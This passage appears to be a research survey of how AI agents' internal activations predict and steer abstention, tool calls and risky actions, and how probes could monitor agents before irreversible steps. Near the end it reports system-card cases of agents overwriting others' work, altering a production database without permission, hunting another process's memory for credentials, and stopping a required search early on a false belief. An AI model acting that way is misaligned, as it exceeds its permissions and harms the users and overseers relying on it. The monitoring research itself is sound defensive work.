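*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests models that answer questions about short videos of simulated physics. Its 1,404 pairs of questions each contain one the model can answer and one it can't. In some pairs, the model can't answer because a wall hides the outcome. In others, the video shows a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, and stops too early. In the rest, the video is complete but the question is *ill-posed*, for instance because it asks about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

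The researchers computed a direction from one type of pair and used it to steer the model on another type, with 50 pairs for each combination. They tried this with a standard prompt and a guided prompt that tells the model to write "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. The table gives averages over eight combinations for directions computed with the standard prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Abstention on answerable questions, before and after adding | Abstention on unanswerable questions, before and after subtracting |
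|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Standard | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Guided | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Standard | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Guided | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | Standard | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | Guided | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

Directions from ill-posed questions affected abstention when visual evidence was missing, and vice versa. In Qwen, a direction from ill-posed questions about the hidden-outcome scenes made the model abstain on every answerable question about chaotic scenes. The direction from the hidden outcomes made it abstain on 90% of them. Yet the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

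Some directions transferred less well. Across scene types, directions from the hidden-outcome group raised Qwen's abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 75%, while those from the chaotic group raised it only to 15%. The direction from videos that stop too early worked well on other chaotic videos but was nearly orthogonal to the other directions, with cosines of at most 0.08. Pramono and colleagues suggest a wall makes it obvious that something is missing, whereas a video that ends early still looks complete.

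The paper describes the standard prompt as a gate that keeps Qwen's internal signal from producing abstention, and describes this gate as partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA. However, adding the directions in the table to Gemma raised abstention by 14 points under both prompts. The evidence for a partial gate comes from directions computed with the guided prompt, which raised abstention by 17 points under the standard prompt and 32 under the guided one.

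Even Qwen's result could arise without a gate, because the guided prompt may just lower the threshold for abstaining. Going from 11% to 54% multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 9.5. If Qwen abstained on 0.1% of answerable questions under the standard prompt, which rounds to the 0% in the table, the same increase in odds would raise the rate only to about 1%. The steering might therefore have been equally strong under both prompts, but Qwen started too far from the threshold under the standard one. Either way, an inspector who saw this signal would also need to know the prompt to predict whether the model would abstain.

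### Three ways to interpret the overlap

The model may combine every reason for declining into one signal that determines whether it answers. The high cosine similarities that Son and colleagues found support this interpretation, as does the direction that Joad and colleagues computed from all their categories. Aaliyan's ablation is evidence against the safety direction being that signal, but a common signal could lie along another direction.

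A second interpretation is that the model represents each reason separately, and the signals converge only near the output, where each makes declining more likely. This fits the low cosine similarities and unequal cross-effects in Qwen3-4B, as well as the video study, where signals with little overlap could have the same effect on behaviour.

The third possibility is that the directions mostly share a style of declining. Son and colleagues found that their common direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". Kazei's steering of Qwen3-1.7B suggests this more directly, since it often changed only the opening of a reply. Three directions at angles of 50° to 81° to one another all had this effect. An angle of 81° is a cosine of 0.16, so a low cosine doesn't show that two directions have different effects.

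Style can't easily explain everything, because steering also changed what the models wrote in their reasoning. In the unspecified bill example, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous before it asked for clarification. Subtracting Kazei's directions turned refusals mostly into wrong answers and left already correct answers intact, which would be surprising if the directions affected only tone. The evidence seems most consistent with separate signals that have a partly shared effect on the output, but the size of the shared part depends heavily on how researchers choose their prompts. The models also have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may organise these signals differently.

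To separate the three interpretations, researchers could have a model abstain without using the language of refusal. It might choose between two letters whose meanings change at random from question to question, or between one tool that acts and another that asks the user. They would compute directions for several reasons from matched pairs, using only prompts on which the model actually behaves as intended, and split each direction into a part common to all reasons and a part specific to one. Then they would remove each part in the middle layers. The interpretations predict different results:

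| Interpretation | Remove the common part | Remove the part specific to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Common decision signal | Abstention falls for every reason | Little change |
| Separate signals that meet at the output | Little change | Abstention falls mainly on ambiguous requests |
| Shared style of declining | Written apologies become rarer, but choices of letter or tool stay the same | Little change in choices |

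The researchers should also check that the model can still tell ambiguous requests from clear ones after each removal. If it can't, abstention might fall because the model no longer detects the ambiguity. The pairs should include questions about facts the model lacks about real people and places, not just questions about invented ones.

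## Internal signals behind an agent's decision to call a tool

A model that is uncertain of its answer to an arithmetic problem can abstain or, if it has a calculator, check the answer. Several teams have recorded models' activations just before this choice. Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far of what happens inside an agent when it decides to act, although most involve calculators and search tools, and many end after a single question.

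### Which questions need a tool

A strong model can add two four-digit numbers without help, while a weak one may need a calculator. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define *tool necessity* separately for each model. They asked each of four models every question ten times without tools. They labelled the tool unnecessary for a model on a question if the model answered correctly all ten times, and necessary otherwise. They then gave the model the tool and recorded whether it made a call.

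Each model had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. A *mismatch* is a question on which the model needed the tool but didn't call it, or called it without needing it. The table gives the mismatch rates, as well as call rates calculated from the published counts. The last column shows the mismatch rate each model would have had if it had never called a tool.

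| Task and model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
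| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In the first row, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 578 of the 4,000 problems but called it for only 438 of them. It also called the calculator for 1,526 of the 3,422 problems it could reliably solve alone. The 140 missed calls and 1,526 unnecessary calls add up to 1,666 errors, or 41.7% of the problems.

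In seven of the eight rows, the model would have had a lower mismatch rate if it had never called a tool. But the rate counts both kinds of error equally, even though an unnecessary calculation only wastes a moment and a missed one may produce a wrong answer. If a missed call counts ten times as much as an unnecessary one, Qwen3-8B's weighted error in arithmetic is about half what it would be if it never called the tool. Unequal weighting doesn't justify Llama 3.2 3B's errors, since it used the calculator more often on problems it could solve than on problems it couldn't.

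The label is strict because a model that gets a problem right 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Raising the number of runs from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems labelled "necessary" from 26.2% to 34.7%. The label also doesn't depend on whether the tool would help. A calculator almost certainly would help, but a search about a common misconception might return the misconception.

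### Separate probes for the need and the call

Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. They scored the probes on held-out questions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and the true labels (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect).

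The probe for whether the model would call a tool scored at least 0.4 across most layers and tokens in nearly every model, on both tasks. The probe for whether the model needed the tool was less consistent, passing 0.4 across many middle and late layers in most models on arithmetic but in much smaller regions on TruthfulQA. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA, compared with 99% and 90% for the call probe.

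The researchers suggest that arithmetic is easier because a problem's difficulty is visible in how it is written. Some of their problems add and subtract up to 39 numbers, and a probe that detected only the expression's length would predict many of the model's failures. A probe's good scores on arithmetic are therefore weak evidence that the model represents its own limits.

The directions for need and call were partly aligned in the middle layers of the Qwen models on arithmetic. They were nearly orthogonal in the late layers of all the models at the last token, just before the model writes its first word. The cosine similarity at the final layer of Llama 3.1 70B was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. As with Kumaran's probes for commitment and correctness, a value near zero means little by itself, especially when the models' calls were only loosely related to their needs. The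 drop from the middle layers to the late ones is more informative because the labels were the same throughout.

### Whether the model recognises the need and ignores it

To find where the mismatches come from, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's prediction at the last token and final layer as the model's own recognition of need. For each question, they compared the true need with the probe's prediction, and that prediction with the model's action, in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In by far the largest group of errors, the probe's prediction was right but the model didn't act accordingly. Many of these errors occurred even when the probe's prediction was almost certain. The researchers call this a *knowing-doing gap*.

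The tracing may exaggerate the gap. The researchers don't report excluding the 70% of questions used to train the probe, and a probe is usually more accurate on its training data. Another of their experiments, on held-out questions, gives a fairer picture. They forced the model to start a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise. If this intervention always works, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate.

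| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch when following the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

The probe extracts useful information that the models' own calls don't reflect. But for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, it was wrong on about a fifth of the new questions, so failures of recognition aren't rare there. The results measure only mismatch, not whether the final answers improved.

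More basically, the model may never use the information that the probe reads. To test for causation, the team steered the two models along the call direction, only on questions where the model had made a mistake. On arithmetic, this corrected 94.5–100% of the mistakes. On TruthfulQA, it stopped at least 97% of the unnecessary calls in both models, and it started 98.4% of the missing calls in Llama but only 66.2% in Qwen. The team had tried several steering strengths first, and they report no comparison with random vectors.

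They didn't steer along the direction for need, arguing that this wouldn't be meaningful because a model's recognition has no visible output. But they could have added that direction and counted the tool calls. An increase would mean the model probably uses the signal, at least to some extent, while no increase would strengthen the claim of a gap.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, ran a test of this kind, though it concerned forbidden actions rather than uncertainty. They put three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated workspace where a stated policy forbade some actions. Each scenario had one version in which the model judged whether to allow or block an action and another in which it chose between tool calls. A probe trained on activations from the judgment version also separated permitted actions from forbidden ones in the tool-call version,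 with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 at the best layers.

Steering the models towards "block" reliably changed their judgments but hardly affected their choices. At the standard strength, it had 1.0–3.6% as much effect on the preference for the forbidden action as a vector designed to change that preference. The researchers chose the steering direction for its effect on the words "allow" and "block", so it might have little to do with how the model assesses the action, which may partly explain the weak effect on choices.

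They therefore also replaced the activations just before the judgment with those from a matching scenario under a different policy. The later preference barely changed when the written judgment stayed the same, but it shifted strongly when the swap changed the written judgment in Mistral. At least in that model, writing "block" affected the preference more than the state that normally precedes it. However, the original policy was still in the prompt, so the model could have used it again without relying on the altered activations.

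Cheng and colleagues had models answer "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool before starting each question. The replies correlated weakly at best with whether the models actually needed one (−0.04 to 0.23), and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed whether the models called a tool on 18–49% of questions, so we can't tell from the replies what the models would have done if they hadn't been asked.

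### Writing the first sentence for the model

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used a similar probe to improve an agent's choices. They built a benchmark of calculation, knowledge and step-by-step execution tasks at three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France, and hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented places. They had each of six models attempt every task once without tools, and labelled the tool necessary if the attempt failed. They then trained a probe on 900 tasks, using activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt.

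Their method, called Probe&Prefill, works in three steps:

1. The model reads the task, and the probe estimates the probability that it needs a tool.
2. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
3. The model continues from that sentence, and may still do the opposite.

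The table shows the results on 2,250 new tasks with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy, before → after | Change in tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2% → 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2% → 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7% → 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1% → 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 79.5% → 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 83.1% → 88.3% | −34% |

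On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls by nearly as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because they also stopped using tools on tasks that required them. Having the models first reason about whether they needed a tool was also unreliable. Both Llama models wrote that they would use a tool but then almost never produced a valid call.

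The average combines a loss of almost ten points in Llama 3.1 8B with a gain of five in Llama 3.3 70B, and the probe's decisions don't explain either change very well. At a threshold of 0.1, the software inserts a sentence telling the smaller model to use a tool in all but the clearest cases, yet the model's accuracy was only 69.2%. The sentence itself seems to have disrupted the model, since accuracy was 79.9% when the researchers instead forced the opening of a tool call or a direct answer at that threshold. The larger model mostly didn't follow the sentence's advice, and its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold, so its improvement seems to come from having some opening sentence rather than from the probe's choice of sentence.

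The Qwen results are better evidence for the probe. With Qwen3-4B, the researchers also tested other signals for choosing the sentence, including the model's probability of starting a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 85.6% with that probability. Asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools gave 87.1%. None of these other signals fully captured the information in the activations about the need for a tool.

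### How clearly models represent the need

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already encode whether they need a tool, whereas Cheng and colleagues found a clear signal in arithmetic and a weaker one in factual questions. The disagreement is hard to judge because the two teams used different metrics. As a rough guide, if half the cases need a tool and the probe's scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a Matthews correlation of about 0.64, and an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.37.

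Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. An invented place name or a multiplication with an answer in the trillions is a sign that a task is hard for any model, so a probe could do well on many of Sun and colleagues' tasks without detecting anything about the particular model.

Checks by Sun and colleagues only partly rule this out. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, did somewhat worse at choosing the sentence, with an accuracy of 82.2% against 84.8% for the original probe at a similar number of calls. The original probe also separated needed from unneeded calls within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, so the probe may partly have learned which kinds a model finds difficult. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the probe is independent of such surface cues.

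They also tested Qwen3-4B on six sets of ordinary questions that it could answer with a search tool. On these questions, AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.80 for a probe trained on their benchmark and 0.64 to 0.84 for probes trained on each set, compared with 0.95 on the benchmark. By the rough conversion above, most of these values are close to Cheng and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, so the two studies agree fairly well when the questions are similar. Models carry some information about whether they need to look up a fact, but much less than one would infer from the benchmark alone.

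### A vector that starts tool calls

Neither team explained how a model decides to call a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using pairs of programming requests that differ in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when the verb was "discuss". The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 300 pairs at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt.

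Adding the vector made the model start a tool call on every held-out "discuss" request, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" request. After the team adjusted the vector's length, it also worked on every test request for web searches, database queries and emails. A random vector of the same length changed none of those decisions.

The vector also affected the agent's decisions in longer customer-service tasks from the τ²-Bench benchmark, though less strongly than in the short prompts. In these tasks, the agent had 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of the calls the agent would have made, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the agent would have written text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively. This is some of the clearest causal evidence from a working agent.

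Gong and colleagues conclude that the instructions for formatting a tool call strongly bias the model towards making one. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 0.85. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress this tendency, and the probability fell to 0.004. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, abstained by default, and recognising a name suppressed that default.

The vector comes from a difference in what the user asked for, not in how sure the model was. It acts on the first token of the reply, which is the same marker whether the model is about to search the web or send an email. The experiments measured only whether that marker appeared, not whether any email that followed was sensible. A strong signal along this vector therefore indicates that a call is coming, but not how much harm the call could do.

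### Runs that settle on the same course

An agent may also settle on an interpretation early and stop responding to new evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 70B. The agent could search for documents, retrieve them and finish with an answer, and the researchers ran it ten times on each of 100 questions that mostly required combining several facts. At each step, they compared the activations from the different runs. Their measure, *representational commitment*, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

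similarity = average of cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

Here **h**ᵢ is the activation vector at the last token of a given step in run *i*. The measure describes how similar the runs have become, unlike Kumaran's commit-readiness, which predicts whether a model will stick to one answer.

Questions with more similar activations at the fourth step also had less variation in the number of steps the agent took, with a correlation of −0.35. At the layers where it was strongest, the correlation was −0.65 in Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.36 in Phi-3 Medium, a smaller model. On another set of questions, the correlation in Llama reached −0.83.

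Much of this has a simpler explanation, because runs that retrieve the same documents will probably have similar activations and behave similarly afterwards. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation better than the activations did (−0.63), and once the researchers controlled for that similarity, the activations no longer helped predict it. The association also appeared only on easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard ones.

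An agent can settle and still be wrong. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Probes trained to predict whether a run would be correct did at best slightly better than chance. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability but can't show that an agent committed too early.

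Activations from three partial runs predicted which questions would produce variable behaviour with an AUROC of 0.81. That figure seems to come from separating the most variable fifth of questions from the least variable fifth. Splitting all the questions at the median instead gave an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama, even with ten runs.

They then told the agent, after its third step, to choose a strategy and stick to it. Its behaviour varied less than with neutral text of the same length, but the reduction relative to the ordinary agent wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy didn't improve. The neutral text made the activations more similar while behaviour became, if anything, more variable, so high similarity can just reflect shared wording. A small steering test was inconclusive, reducing variation on two questions but not on three.

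The measure would also be awkward to use before a consequential action. Repeating a search several times does little harm, but an agent can't repeat a payment to see whether the runs agree unless it has a realistic simulation.

### Gathering information and committing

Calling a calculator or a search tool usually reduces uncertainty, so an agent should be more likely to do it when its confidence is low. Low confidence should make the agent less likely to call a tool that sends money or deletes a file, because that commits it to a course of action and may be impossible to undo.

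Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly by itself and *r* of answering correctly after using a tool, and that the call costs *c*. With the same gain *g* and loss *l* as in the threshold rule, answering directly is worth *p*(*g* + *l*) − *l* on average, and using the tool first is worth *r*(*g* + *l*) − *l* − *c*. The model should therefore call the tool if

*p* < *r* − *c*/(*g* + *l*)

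With *g* = 1, *l* = 4, *r* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.05, the agent should call the tool whenever its confidence is below 0.97. Cheng and colleagues label need as if the tool always worked and calling it had no downside, in which case even slight doubt justifies a call. The inequality is reversed for a committing action, so the agent should act only if *p* is above the threshold. A hotel assistant that is 70% sure the second hotel has a room should call its search tool but not its cancellation tool.

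In the calculator experiments, calling the tool is the cautious alternative to committing to an answer, but in a payment system the call itself is the commitment. A direction that predicts calls in both settings could therefore correlate with doubt in the first and confidence in the second. The tool's name doesn't always show which kind of call it is, since the same email tool can gather information by asking the user for a date or commit somebody to a contract by accepting it. *POLAR* (2026) handles part of this problem outside the model, with a hand-written description of how reversible each tool's effects are and a check before the call goes through.

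No published study seems to have probed or steered a model's uncertainty just before an irreversible action. The tool in Gong and colleagues' email experiment comes close to this case, but the model's uncertainty didn't vary. Chen and colleagues studied actions that a policy forbids, and measured preferences among listed options in a simulation. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) applies probes to a command-line agent before each action, but its probes are trained to separate harmful actions from benign ones. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tests whether probes can still predict mistaken tool calls when somebody is trying to mislead the agent, but a call can be mistaken whether or not the agent was unsure about it.

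An agent can also gather information before acting by asking clarifying questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants and to improve its later tool calls. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can classify a question as ambiguous and still rarely ask what the user meant. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details for a tool call.

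Researchers have looked for this signal inside models that answer questions. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses probes to find the parts of the activations that indicate an ambiguous question, and steers models between answering directly and asking or declining. There seems to be no equivalent study of an agent choosing between asking the user a question and taking an action with lasting effects. The work on settled runs is only indirectly relevant to the decision to stop, because it predicts how much the number of steps will vary, not whether the agent will stop at a particular step.

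## Reading an agent's willingness to act from its activations

Someone checking an agent before a risky step would want to know what the agent is about to do, whether that step is likely to be right, and whether the agent will stand by it. Researchers have measured all three inside language models, but mostly in separate studies and on models answering questions rather than taking actions. Nobody seems to have tested the three measurements together in an agent, though some developers already run related probes on their models.

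### Three readings before a consequential step

Suppose the hotel assistant is working towards cancelling the room. The harness can hold back the cancellation command while probes read the model's activations.

The *evidence reading* estimates the probability that the step will turn out well. To train this probe, the inspector collects many proposed cancellations, determines which were right, and fits the probe to those outcomes. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses a similar method on models that write plans. It averages the activations over the tokens of a proposed action and trains a probe to predict whether the action is valid at that point in the plan. An inspector needs to predict more than validity, because cancelling an existing booking is valid even if the other hotel is full.

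The *readiness reading* predicts whether the agent will stand by the step. Kumaran found such a signal, called commit-readiness, by letting models withdraw answers they had given. For the assistant, the inspector could copy the conversation, show the copy its proposed cancellation, and let it send or withdraw the command. The agent handling the real booking never sees this choice. The probe learns to predict the copy's choice from activations recorded before the choice is offered.

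The *action reading* predicts the next tool call and is the easiest of the three to obtain. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call a tool, and did so before the models had generated any reasoning. Accuracy was above 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 95% in three. The reading is redundant once the agent has written the command, so an inspector needs it earlier, while there is time to prepare a check.

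Probes can also work in agents that take many steps. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) looks for what it calls pressure states late in long tasks. It averages the activations over the first five tokens of each action, and trains and tests the probe on different runs. The AUROC was 0.921 for Qwen3-14B on one travel-planning benchmark and 0.841 for Qwen3-32B on another. By then the agent has started writing the action, but a harness can still stop the command before it runs.

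The inspector has to compare the evidence reading with the tool's threshold, such as the introduction's 0.95 for an irreversible cancellation. The loss used to set each threshold has to come from outside the probes, for instance from hand-written tool descriptions like those in *POLAR*. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes interactions. Such a probe could help pick out cases that need a stricter threshold, although the next step in a high-stakes conversation may be harmless.

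### When the readings disagree

Each kind of disagreement suggests a different problem, or no problem at all:

| Evidence | Readiness | Action coming | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Yes | Rashness: the agent will stand by a step that it has weak grounds for |
| Low | Low | Yes | The command comes from habit or the wording of the request, not from an assessment of the step |
| High | Low | Yes | The agent is following an instruction to proceed, despite doubts that the evidence doesn't support |
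| High | High | No | A rule, a missing tool or an unfinished earlier step is holding the agent back |
| High | Low | No | Over-abstention, or a high threshold that the stakes justify |
| Low | High | No | The agent might act on weak grounds if a rule or the prompt didn't prevent it |

A rash agent may have a low threshold for acting, or it may wrongly believe the step is right. The evidence probe was trained on outcomes, so it can read low even when the agent is confident. To find out which explanation applies, the inspector can change the stakes and the evidence separately. If readiness stays the same when the first hotel withdraws its promise to reinstate cancelled rooms, the agent is probably ignoring the stakes. If readiness stays high after a search shows the second hotel is full, the agent is ignoring the evidence.

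If an agent acts when evidence and readiness are both low, its problem resembles the gap Cheng and colleagues found between needing a tool and calling it. So a limit in the harness would probably help more than better confidence estimates.

Many disagreements will just be probe errors. If each of the three readings is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will be wrong on about 27% of steps. The readings also depend on the prompt. In the video study, a direction that made Qwen abstain under one prompt had almost no effect under another, so the inspector has to set the cut-offs separately for each set of instructions.

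### False alarms when unwarranted steps are rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and 2% of them are unwarranted commitments. A probe detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other steps.

| | Unwarranted commitments | Other steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged steps are real problems, even though the probe is good by the standards of published work. The inspector therefore checks about 3.7 steps for each real problem. Checking is worthwhile if the harm from an unwarranted commitment is more than 3.7 times the burden of a check, assuming the checks always catch the problem. A cancelled room easily meets that threshold, but an unnecessary web search probably doesn't.

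False alarms also add up within a task. An agent that takes 20 sound steps has a 64% chance of triggering at least one, if the alarms are independent. A user who has to approve something in most tasks may soon start approving everything.

The probe in this example is also better than most. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, detecting 90% of unwarranted commitments with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.921 would detect about 64% of them, and one with an AUROC of 0.841 would detect about 41%.

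Checking fewer steps can help more than improving the probe. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 steps use tools whose effects can't be undone, and 50 of those 500 are unwarranted. The same probe, applied only to these steps, would flag about 68, of which 45 would be unwarranted. The share of flagged steps that are unwarranted rises from 27% to about two-thirds because unwarranted steps are more common in this group. The inspector would miss unwarranted steps elsewhere, but an agent can usually recover from those.

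### Probes in Gemini

The best evidence on using probes in practice comes from a different task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise such prompts. Their work informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs on public versions of Gemini. These probes classify the user's request and don't measure whether an agent is sure enough to act.

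The probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to respond. The main probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify each prompt. Its overall error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe accepts prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Flash decides those in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than either method alone, though these figures are very uncertain. An agent's harness could use the same arrangement, with a larger model or a person deciding the middle cases.

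The error figures depend on how the researchers weighted mistakes. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the probes run on a huge number of harmless prompts. For an agent with access to a production database, a developer might reasonably count missing a deletion more heavily than a false alarm. That would change the cut-off and perhaps the choice of probe.

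Accuracy fell sharply on inputs much longer than those in the training data. Kramár and colleagues created these inputs by combining attack requests with whole code repositories. The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed.

| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 9.98% | 87.88% |
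| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Averaging partly explains the linear probe's failure. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average, however suspicious it is. A probe that takes the highest-scoring short window avoids this dilution. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

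An agent's history grows in a similar way as it collects search results, files and error messages. A probe trained on the first few steps of short tasks may therefore fail late in a long one, even if its AUROC on short tasks is high. Conversations that became malicious gradually were also harder for the windowed probe, which missed 26.25% of those attacks. In agent tasks, the reason to stop often emerges gradually as well.

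### What Anthropic has read inside its agents

Developers often publish a *system card*, a report on their tests of a new model. Anthropic first included tools from mechanistic interpretability in its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. In later cards, it applied these tools to agents that write code and use computers.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the most relevant experiment. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the agent had done something destructive without permission, such as overwriting another developer's work or changing a production database when asked only a diagnostic question. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue from that point many times.

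They then steered the model with vectors for emotions and character traits. Vectors for calm states such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, the calm vectors were also more active before destructive actions than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think, while the vectors for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

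This is closer to a consequential action than any of the calculator and search experiments, and it includes both prediction and intervention. The vectors seem to affect whether the model stops to think, and therefore whether it notices the risk, but they don't measure its confidence in the action. An agent could be calm because it has checked everything or because it has checked nothing, so an inspector would still need an evidence reading.

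Anthropic also found that the effect of a feature for unsafe and risky code depended on its strength. The feature was active in a session where the agent lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another process's memory for them. Turning the feature down made the agent finish the job by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the credential search, because the agent more often recognised the danger and refused. In other settings, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common before a larger increase produced refusals. An inspector therefore can't assume that a higher reading always means the agent is more likely to act.

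Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training. One probe flagged an agent that had instructions to search a collection of papers exhaustively but made a single tool call, concluded that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. Anthropic then applied a *natural language autoencoder*, a network that turns activations into short written descriptions. The descriptions referred to the agent running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

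If the descriptions are accurate, the agent stopped because it was mistaken about its budget, and changing its threshold for searching would not correct that belief. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can include invented details. When the company used probes, descriptions and follow-up questions to measure whether the model recognised that it was being tested, the three measures agreed only weakly. A plausible description of why an agent stopped is therefore a hypothesis to test, for example by making the remaining budget more prominent and running the step again.

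Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two patterns that matter for the three readings. In some transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before reasoning at length about whether to take it. In others, the model took a consequential step that the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. Such an agent could appear both confident and ready to act. An inspector would have to check the conversation for the approval, because the activations would show only that the model represented one. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

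### Comparing versions of a model

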